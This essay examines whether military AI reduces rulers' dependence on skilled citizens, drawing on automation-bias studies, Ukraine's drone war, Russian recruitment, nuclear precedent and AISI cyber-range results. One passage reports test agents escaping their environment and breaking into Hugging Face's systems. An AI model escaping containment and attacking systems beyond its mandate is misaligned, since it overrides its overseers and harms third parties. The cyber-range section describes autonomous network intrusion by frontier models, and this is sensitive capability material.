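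Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that armies that adopt AI will become more complicated organisations, and that enemies will attack the data and judgement these armies depend on. In their abstract, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they predict uncertainty and friction rather than fast robotic wars. Such an army would need people to check its data and notice attempts at deception.

But judgement can become more valuable without more people having to exercise it. A commander can decide once how certain a system must be and apply that rule to thousands of cases. Israel used a system called Lavender to search for suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who study how people use machine advice, say that this use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders made the most important judgement, and the people who handled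 each case had less to decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay may be right that war will still depend on human beings, but rulers may need rather few of them.

### Do people who know more about AI trust it less?

People who judge a machine's advice may show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice that deserves trust. Automation bias may have contributed to the Patriot accidents of 2003. Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly. Kahn and her co-authors say that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

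*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. The study surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In China and Russia it covered only people in cities. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

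After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant was shown ten more pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After each answer, a "team member" usually offered advice, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

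Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They measured knowledge with a short quiz, familiarity by whether people had heard or read about AI, and experience by their use of AI applications and their programming. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after advice from an AI.

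| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, and if it applies to armies, a little AI education could be worse than none. But the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much people relied on the machine, not just how much they relied on it wrongly. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and someone who is almost guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. The people with the most AI knowledge may have resisted bad advice, or they may have ignored good advice too.

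Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring actual mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the comparison group had an 18.2% chance, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

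Cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been properly tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had and 4.6% when it had not, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public.

The two groups seemed equally prone to reject good advice, with cadets doing so in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet it includes 1,592 rounds, when only about 1,560 easier rounds should have had any AI advice (702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Participants who were right, received matching advice and kept their answer may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

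Kahn and colleagues found that people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, after accounting for whether they were cadets or members of the public. So something other than knowledge of AI seems to explain the cadets' better performance, although they scored almost twice as high as the public on that measure. It may have been military training or the way West Point selects its students, but the researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause. The public had also answered in 2022, before many of them could have used a chatbot. If training was responsible, an army could teach its own officers this kind of judgement without waiting for a whole society to learn it.

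### More use does not always mean more skill

By 2026, US forces were using AI in war on a large scale. Their Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. According to press reports cited by Kahn and colleagues, during the war against Iran it gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Earlier, a twenty-person cell in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand people.

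These results fit poorly with the forecast in *Engines of Power* that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable. Ding and Dafoe could fairly reply that one successful targeting system does not transform an army, just as Russia's mines did not electrify its forces. But Maven also raises a difficulty for the argument for broad skill, because it increased the army's use of AI while reducing the number of people the task required by about 99%. That left twenty people, who may be harder to replace.

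AI can be widely used by people who don't understand it. Kahn and colleagues point out that most people use AI without realising it, for example in everyday products. In the 2022 survey, only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both questions of the AI quiz correctly. Among the West Point cadets in 2025, 33 of 236 did so, or 14%. Two quiz questions are a poor test of practical ability, and some capable people might fail them. Even so, a country that counted everyone who uses AI as skilled would greatly overestimate how many skilled people its army could call on.

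The comparison between the United States and China also depends on what one counts. China looks strong on research spending, scientific papers and patents. Ding gives more weight to software engineering, how many firms use new technology and how well they absorb it, and he puts the United States ahead on these measures. In his 2025 reply to reviewers, he still thought the United States was well placed to win the race to spread AI. His judgement is about economies, and neither set of measures shows how many soldiers can integrate or repair an AI system.

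China and the United States are both trying to train more people. Since 2019, China's 1+X scheme has let vocational students earn certificates in practical skills, including some related to AI, alongside their diplomas. Ding considers the workforce programmes in the US CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, a good long-term investment if the government carries them out in full. He also warns against turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers. A state can draw some of its skilled people from abroad, and a ruler who attracts foreign engineers may gain their skill without having to offer his own public anything for it.

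Military officers' AI training is further along than the figures for the public might suggest. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, including those who study English or politics, and made the relationship between humans and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that also aims for a trained corps, urging states to train the people who use or approve military AI.

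China, like the United States and Russia, is experimenting with AI in its command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Ding and Dafoe cite the analyst Elsa Kania, who observed that Chinese military planners have focused on "trump card" weapons that could counter American strengths, and that this focus would probably shape their approach to AI. If she is right, China's forces may put more effort into a few impressive systems than into teaching ordinary units to use AI, regardless of what the country's schools teach.

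### Can AI make up for a lack of skill?

In the practice rounds of the aircraft experiment, cadets were right 77% of the time and the comparable public 52%. If both groups accepted every answer from a tool that was right 95% of the time, both would be right 95% of the time and the cadets' advantage would disappear. An army with such a tool would have little reason to look for people who were good at recognising aircraft.

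Suppose the enemy changes the appearance of its aircraft, and the tool's accuracy falls to 50%. Anyone who keeps accepting its answers, however skilled, will be right half the time. Cadets who notice the problem and return to their own judgement may still be right 77% of the time, provided the change has not confused them as well. Prior skill therefore matters much more when the tool fails than when it works.

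Keeping that skill in reserve is difficult. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of a more accurate tool get less practice at spotting its mistakes. An army might deal with this by having a small team test the tool constantly and warn everyone when it fails. The other soldiers would then need to recognise aircraft without it, which is an old military skill rather than a new AI skill.

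AI might also reduce the need for the engineers at the centre of Ding's theory. Wei and Solingen ask whether it differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and might drive its own spread. An AI system can, for example, write some of the software that connects it to other equipment. If such systems become reliable enough to do most of that work, a shortage of engineers would matter much less, and armies with little skill infrastructure could catch up faster than Russia did with electricity. Soldiers would still have to replace broken cameras and mend damaged drones, but many could learn to do so without knowing much about AI.

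## What has the war in Ukraine shown?

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the closest thing to a test of whether a technically skilled public strengthens an army, and of what a government gives its people when it needs them. Both armies do much of their killing with small drones, and Ukraine at first relied heavily on civilians to build and program them. Most of that work required soldering, radio and ordinary programming skills rather than AI skills, so the war is mainly a test of broad technical skill. AI skill becomes important only as software takes over more of the flying.

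### From volunteer workshops to Brave1

Ukrainian volunteers began supplying the army with technology after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Aerorozvidka, a group of drone enthusiasts and programmers, built early versions of Delta, a shared digital map of friendly and enemy forces. The charity Army SOS developed Kropyva, tablet software that helps gunners find and hit targets. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, civilians took online courses in assembling FPV drones and built them at home or in small workshops, mostly from Chinese parts.

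FPV drones suited this way of working because they are easy to modify. Kateryna Bondar explains in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that the same airframe can be a bomber, a scout or a radio relay, depending on what a unit attaches to it. Her report for CSIS, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Ukrainian engineers also saved time by adapting open-source autopilots and image-recognition software. They trained small models on small datasets, and these models run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. This is close to broad AI skill, although engineers did most of it rather than the general public.

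Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the state's Defence Procurement Agency supplied 2.4 million of the three million that the armed forces obtained that year. A soldier was therefore far more likely to receive a factory-made drone bought by the ministry than one made in someone's home.

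Units can still choose some of their own equipment through Brave1 Market, an online shop run by a government body that supports defence start-ups. A unit records a hit on video in Delta, Brave1 verifies it, and the unit receives points to spend on drones, ground robots or jamming equipment. Units also earn points for reconnaissance, deliveries and evacuating the wounded. In the market's first year, more than 400 units used points to order equipment worth $1 billion and received about 500,000 items, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year* (2026). Items in stock arrived in an average of seven days. Units can also buy components, according to Ukrinform's *DM Fedorov*, so those with a capable workshop can adapt drones to their own sector of the front.

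The points that Ukraine's army awards its units give some idea of how much it values skill. In August 2025 a unit earned eight points for a tank and 25 for a Russian drone pilot, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The values evidently change, since Janes lists 40 points for destroying a tank and 12 for causing a casualty. But awarding more points for one pilot than for three tanks suggests that Ukrainian planners thought trained pilots unusually dangerous, hard for Russia to replace, or both.

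The scheme also concentrates equipment in crews that already score well, since they get more drones and can then score more. A weak unit that might improve with better equipment earns less of it. About 95% of drone units have joined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

### How much of the fighting do drone crews do?

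Estimates of Ukraine's drone output differ by a factor of two. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year, according to Euronews (2026). Kyiv Post (2026) reports that most independent estimates are five or six million for 2026, up from four million in 2025. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) gives a firmer figure, that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. The headline overstates this, because the rise is about 270% and covers only one agency's deliveries.

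According to every Ukrainian estimate, drones cause most Russian casualties. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former defence ministry official, put the share for all drones at 70% to 80% in May 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026). Nobody can verify these figures independently, and Moscow does not publish full casualty data. Video makes hits harder to invent, but it may not show whether a wounded soldier later returned to duty.

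Ukraine has a separate branch for drone warfare, the Unmanned Systems Forces. In spring 2026 its commander, Robert Brovdi, said it had 2.5% of the military's personnel and had caused 31% of the Russian casualties inflicted by drones in April, according to Censor.NET's *Russia’s losses have exceeded its mobilization numbers for fifth consecutive month* (2026). He had made a stronger claim in 2025, when Aktuálně.cz's *Hluboká smrtící zóna." Šéf ukrajinských dronařů má plán, jak zabíjet Rusy* quoted him as saying that drone units were 2% of the military and caused a third of all enemy losses.

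The share of soldiers who work with drones is higher than either figure (one in 40 or 50) because ordinary brigades have their own drone crews. Units outside Brovdi's branch caused the remaining 69% of drone casualties in April. If their crews caused as many casualties per person as Brovdi's, drone units would make up about 8% of the military (2.5% divided by 0.31). The true share is probably higher, because Brovdi's branch includes some of the best units and other crews are likely to cause fewer casualties per person. In a force of about a million, 8% is 80,000 people, which is far more than a few hundred specialists but well under 1% of Ukraine's population.

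### Did Russia manage without civilian skill?

Volunteers in Russia also bought and built drones, but the state played a larger part in spreading what worked. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a centre that combines combat detachments with training, analysis and equipment development. Its crews targeted Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles, especially on the roads into Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine then held. Rubicon also taught its methods to other units. At Alabuga, in Tatarstan, a large factory makes Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, partly with the labour of students from its own technical college. Russia was also the first to use large numbers of FPV drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so jamming cannot cut them off from their pilots.

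Ukrainian officials seem unsure how many drones Russia makes. The General Staff says Russia plans to make more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, three million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). Ukrainian intelligence assessments cited by TechRadar (2026) put its total output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. Both estimates are large. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports 408,000 hits on Russian drones between January and late October 2026, which would be more than a fifth of a year's output if the lower estimate is right.

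Russia is a poor test of whether a state with factories and instructors can do without a skilled public, because its public is skilled. Like Ukraine, it inherited a strong technical education system from the Soviet Union and has many engineers and programmers. The two countries differed in how freely soldiers, volunteers and small firms could act on their own ideas, and in supply. China has banned the sale of important drone components to Ukraine, as CSIS notes, and Russia has more people and more heavy industry.

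Russia's experience is better evidence that central organisation can make up for a late start. Rubicon was formed two and a half years into the full-scale war. The harm from such a delay depends on how quickly weapons change. Suppose one side needs four weeks to counter a new jamming method and the other needs twelve. If a new method appears every 16 weeks, the faster side is exposed for 25% of the time and the slower side for 75%. If one appears only once a year, the figures are about 8% and 23%, which the slower side may be able to tolerate. According to CSIS, either side can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encrypted software takes much longer to reproduce.

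Central control can also waste skill. In September 2024 two of Russia's best-known drone specialists, call signs Ernest and Goodwin, died in an infantry assault after their commander broke up their unit. They had recorded a video accusing him of sending them to assault as punishment. The regiment had enough skilled people, but an officer could use them as ordinary infantry despite their value to the army.

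Ukraine has become more centralised. Its ministry buys in bulk, Brave1 verifies results, and units recorded 1.8 million mission results in one part of Delta in September 2026. The workshops gave Ukraine an early advantage, but Ukraine and Russia now both depend on large factories, organised training and shared data.

### When the drone steers itself

An FPV pilot has to control height, direction and speed by hand, often with a picture that arrives two or three seconds late. The last stretch is the hardest because Russian troops protect valuable equipment with jammers that cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres, just when a pilot most needs to correct the drone's course. Soldiers told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30% to 50%.

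Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile navigation, takes over for this stretch. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks on to it. A small onboard computer then tracks the target through the camera and steers towards it, so jamming no longer stops the attack. One company's module costs $50 to $100. CSIS reports that guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that a pilot can learn to use such functions in half an hour to a day.

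The difference in success rates greatly changes how many drones a crew needs for each hit. If every flight has the same independent chance of success, the average number needed is 1 divided by that chance. The table uses the midpoints of CSIS's ranges for ordinary pilots, highly skilled pilots and guided drones, and assumes that each crew makes ten flights a day.

| | Chance of a hit per flight | Drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit | Crews needed for 100 hits a day |
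|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot without guidance | 12.5% | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Highly skilled pilot without guidance | 40% | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Pilot with guidance | 75% | 1.3 | 2 | 14 |

When crews fly by hand, one highly skilled crew does the work of about three ordinary ones. A crew with automated guidance and a day's extra training does almost twice as well as the experts did by hand. Pilots with rare talent would therefore lose much of the bargaining power they could once have had.

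The gain may be smaller, however. CSIS also describes guided strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed. That matches a rise from 20% to between 70% and 80%, but an ordinary pilot who starts at 12.5% would reach only 38% to 50% and need two or three drones per hit, about the same as a highly skilled pilot without guidance. The rates come from interviews, some with companies that sell the equipment, rather than from a count of flights. They may also leave out drones lost on the way. If a third of guided drones never got within sight of a target and 75% of the rest hit it, the overall rate would be 50%.

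Newer evidence comes from a trial in September 2026. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six hit it at least twice, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). A system that hits 75% of the time would get at least two hits in three attempts about 84% of the time, so six passes out of seven is what one would expect if CSIS's rate were right. But a system with a 60% hit rate would pass almost two-thirds of the time, and the ministry does not mention decoys or enemy jamming.

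National totals neither confirm nor refute the claimed effect of guidance. Ukraine recorded 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, or 27 for every 100 FPV drones supplied, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026). It recorded another two million in 2026 by 17 November, according to UA.NEWS's *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026), a pace that would give about 2.3 million for the year. Dividing that by the eight or nine million FPV drones Ukraine planned to make in 2026 gives about the same rate as in 2025. With the independent estimates of total output for both years, the rate instead doubles from about 20% to about 41%. Bombers that return and strike again distort both calculations.

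It is also unclear how many drones have AI guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5%. Yet the ministry was still choosing which systems to recommend in September 2026. It says successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026 but does not give the starting number.

Even with automated guidance, the pilot still has to plan a route, notice from the signal readings that jamming has begun, tell a real vehicle from a decoy and decide whether to attack. The half-hour to a day of training covers only the automated functions. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, because a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might make an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

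More of the technical work moves to engineers. Fitting one company's kit to a new type of drone can take several weeks to a month, and developers must keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its camouflage. A few firms can do this for the whole army. Guidance therefore helps an army whose recruits have little technical skill, as long as it has good engineers and can get their updates to the front quickly.

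### Who holds the ground?

Casualty figures understate the importance of infantry. Drones may cause 70% to 80% of Russian casualties, but the figures don't measure the work of holding a village or a trench. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that controlling territory, unlike destroying a target, requires people on the ground. It adds that software cannot match the judgement of experienced soldiers, and that wars also depend on a nation's will to fight. Ferguson's *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues from history that when two technologically equal states fight for survival, each escalates until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome.

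Russian tactics fit this view fairly well. In UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament who now serves in Ukraine's army, says that Russia still takes ground with infantry, but that assault groups that once numbered dozens now often consist of only a few people. Drones have made massed attacks too deadly, but soldiers still have to walk into a position to take it. Brovdi claims that drones killed or wounded 156,735 Russians between December 2025 and April 2026, while Russia recruited 148,400. Even if both numbers are right, the army may not have shrunk by the difference, because some of the wounded return to duty.

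At least one case weakens the claim that only infantry can take ground. In April 2026, Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian casualties (The Decoder, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, 2026). The defenders surrendered. However, people steered the robots in a comparable attack in December 2024, and capturing one position is little evidence that robots could hold a town among hostile civilians.

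Ukraine's drone production has not freed it from its disadvantage in numbers either. Millions of drones have helped its army hold out against Russia's larger one, but have not enabled it to retake all its territory. In November 2026 Zelensky said that Ukraine was ready for a ceasefire along the current front line, which he called a "very big compromise" (Culverwell, 2026, *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*).

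The need for infantry affects politics as well as tactics. Unless machines take over the infantry's work too, a ruler still needs many people in the trenches, but not necessarily skilled ones. He may be able to draft or pay them, and bargain separately with a much smaller number of pilots and engineers.

### A reversal in Kyiv and bonuses in Moscow

On 22 July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that gave the prosecutor general, a political appointee, control over the country's two main anti-corruption bodies. Zelensky signed it the same day. Crowds protested in Kyiv that evening and in other cities over the following days, although martial law restricts public gatherings. These were the largest protests against the government since the full-scale invasion. Within two days Zelensky proposed a bill to restore the bodies' independence, and on 31 July parliament passed it by 331 votes to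 none.

This episode is consistent with the argument for citizen leverage, but it has other possible explanations. The government depended on its citizens to fight, donate and build weapons, and when they objected it restored a check on its own power rather than offering them money. However, the protesters did not stop making drones or leave their units. The government may have feared that they would become less willing to help, but it could also have feared the crowds or the next election. Ukrainians had overturned a presidential election result by mass protest in 2004 and driven out a president in 2014, long before the army needed drone engineers.

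The government also faced pressure from European leaders, who criticised the law. Ukraine relies on European money and wants to join the European Union, which treats independent anti-corruption bodies as an important part of reform. European money also pays for some of the drones. In July 2026 the European Commission disbursed another €1 billion for them under a €90 billion loan, according to EEAS's *EU launches Ukraine defence industrial partnership, Drone Deal and disburses €1 billion*. European and domestic pressure came in the same nine days, so it is impossible to tell from the timing how much effect each had. Each may also have strengthened the other, since a large protest made it easier for European governments to say that they were siding with Ukrainians.

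Ukraine's need for people has also led to compulsion. The state drafts men from the age of 25, stops most men of military age from leaving the country and has held no national elections under martial law. Volunteers have more say, because many brigades advertise for recruits and let them choose a role, including work with drones. This is a small concession to people with useful skills, and it does not reduce the government's power.

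Russia has recruited soldiers mostly by paying them. From August 2024 the federal government gave each new contract soldier 400,000 roubles for signing, and Moscow's city government added 1.9 million. Together these exceeded two years of average Russian pay, not counting the soldier's monthly salary. Later measures let recruits write off large debts. The state also gives regions recruitment quotas, pressures employers and public institutions, and recruits students, foreigners and people in occupied Ukraine, as The Kyiv Independent reports. It has not offered recruits a greater say in how the country is governed. Many technical workers who opposed the war or feared the draft have emigrated.

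The bonuses are large concessions. They suggest that even a harsh ruler who needs volunteers may have to pay heavily for them, but they count against the stronger claim that he must offer political rights, which are harder to withdraw than cash once the war is over. The size of the bonuses also seems to reflect a shortage of men willing to risk death rather than a shortage of skill, since they went to recruits in general and not only to pilots or engineers.

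Comparing two countries cannot show how much the need for skilled people mattered. Ukraine was already a competitive democracy with a habit of protest, was fighting for its survival and depended on foreign money. Russia was an autocracy with oil revenue and a population more than three times as large. Any of these differences could explain why one government gave way to protesters and the other paid recruits. But Russia has built a formidable drone force without giving its people more political rights, which is enough to refute any claim that this never happens.

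Moscow would face a harder test if money stopped attracting enough recruits. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's General Staff is prepared to call up around 300,000 people in 2026 and as many again in 2027 if needed. Russia's previous mobilisation, in September 2022, led hundreds of thousands to leave the country. Another might provide enough soldiers but drive away some of the engineers whom the drone factories need.

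## Is access to the most advanced AI more decisive?

Ukraine's drones run on small models that many engineers can adapt, but only a few companies can build a frontier model, and they can decide who uses it. If such a model could shut down an enemy's networks or design weapons that no rival could match, a ruler might gain more from controlling it than from a public skilled in AI. Supporters of this view argue that being ahead in AI research makes it easier to get further ahead, and that a few people can direct a huge number of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. They add that the chips these agents run on are scarce enough for governments to control.

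### How a small lead might grow

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. A company with enough chips could run 10,000 copies of it, doing the work of a million human researchers. Even if all that labour made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival that reached the same point a year later would be ten years of progress behind the leader. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this could end in a "strategic monopoly", in which one state can impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons.

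Research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it, so a million extra researchers may bring only a tenfold gain. Ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, and people who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) allow for both effects in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that decade. Even on conservative assumptions, they expect it to grow ten-million-fold in the decade after AI equals human researchers. That leaves a wide margin for delays from experiments and equipment that AI cannot speed up, but only if AI can do almost all the mental work of research.

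They also use a toy model to show how a lead could widen. Two economies follow the same growth path, and one is ahead by a fixed time, c. If an economy's size at time t is e^(t^n), the leader's size divided by the follower's is:

e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

With n = 1, growth is exponential, and a leader who is one period ahead is always about 2.7 times as large as the follower. With n = 2, the growth rate keeps rising, and the same one-period lead makes the leader 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. A rival who trails by only a few months may therefore be close or hopelessly outmatched, depending on how much the leader achieves in those months.

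### Few people, many agents

Jim Mitre of RAND asked US senators in 2025 what the government would do if a company's next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1% of human programmers. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned that such AI might enable a first cyber strike that left the enemy unable to launch a cyberattack in return. An attack on that scale would once have needed many specialists, any of whom could refuse or resign, but with AI agents a ruler would mainly need chips and electricity.

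Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about whole economies. A state's influence used to depend on its wealth and population. Because AI turns capital into labour, they expect power to depend on how capable a state's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They compare chips to uranium. Taiwan is central to producing advanced chips. Governments could track chip shipments and build location checks into the hardware.

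Power concentrated in a few data centres is also easier to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to hack or even bomb any project that seems likely to produce a monopoly. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is one reason they oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence, since China could watch the site by satellite. They therefore believe that a decisive lead is possible but that a state would be unwise to try for one. The deterrent might not work, because a government might hesitate to start a war over a data centre whose progress it could not measure.

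A small staff may also struggle to control a large number of agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how the agents escaped their test environment and found previously unknown weaknesses in the process. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. A ruler who replaced human hackers with agents would not have to worry about resignations, but the agents might start a conflict he had not ordered.

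### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for military strength that does not depend on a large or contented population. The Manhattan Project, which built the first ones, employed more than 100,000 people and, according to Hendrycks and his co-authors, cost 0.4% of American GDP. But a state that already has the weapons can maintain and launch them with a small corps.

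The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. North Korea has a tiny economy, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally. Nuclear weapons changed this because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

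A frontier model has no comparable effect by itself. A state can use one to steal secrets, disable computers, get advice and design equipment, but it still needs other weapons, and usually soldiers, to turn any of these into a victory. A warhead also keeps most of its value when a rival builds a better one, whereas the best model in the world in January may be ordinary by the autumn. A state that relies on having the best model must therefore keep paying for new ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, note that nuclear technology requires visible facilities with few other uses, while civilian and military AI systems are often identical.

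Nuclear weapons have also helped rulers less than the comparison suggests. North Korea's arsenal protects it from invasion, but the United States, with a much larger one, has not been able to make North Korea disarm. Russia has nuclear weapons and still had to recruit hundreds of thousands of soldiers for the war in Ukraine. If AI followed the same pattern, it would reduce a ruler's need for people in some military tasks but not in others.

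Existing nuclear weapons also limit what an AI lead could achieve. To attack a nuclear state safely, the leading state would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed every weapon. Fearon doubts that AI could provide either. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The target could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide bombs in the attacker's cities. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest, however, that AI might make the oceans "transparent" enough to reveal submarines. Fearon's argument is stronger, because the attacker would have to find almost every weapon to prevent retaliation. But it doesn't apply to states without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine.

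### What frontier models can do to a network

A model can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, so access to the best model should matter most there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber tasks whose length it measures by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then substantially exceeded that trend.

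AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

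Two models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, before the end of the year, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

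GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run against this network and its successor succeeded in every run, which is the best evidence that access to the most advanced models matters. On a general test, GPT-5.6 Sol might look only somewhat weaker, but a modest lead can determine whether an attack on a particular target succeeds. Money would hardly limit an attacker, since a hundred runs at $168 each would cost less than $17,000.

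The test was easier than a real attack. A setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

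Even here, success depends on more than the model. Booz Allen, a defence contractor with an interest in selling such systems, argues that risk should be measured by the model together with its software, tools and freedom to act. AISI's results partly support this, as it expects better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance to improve the models' performance. A state would need skilled people for this work, but probably a few hundred rather than a large part of the population.

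### Who gets to use the best models?

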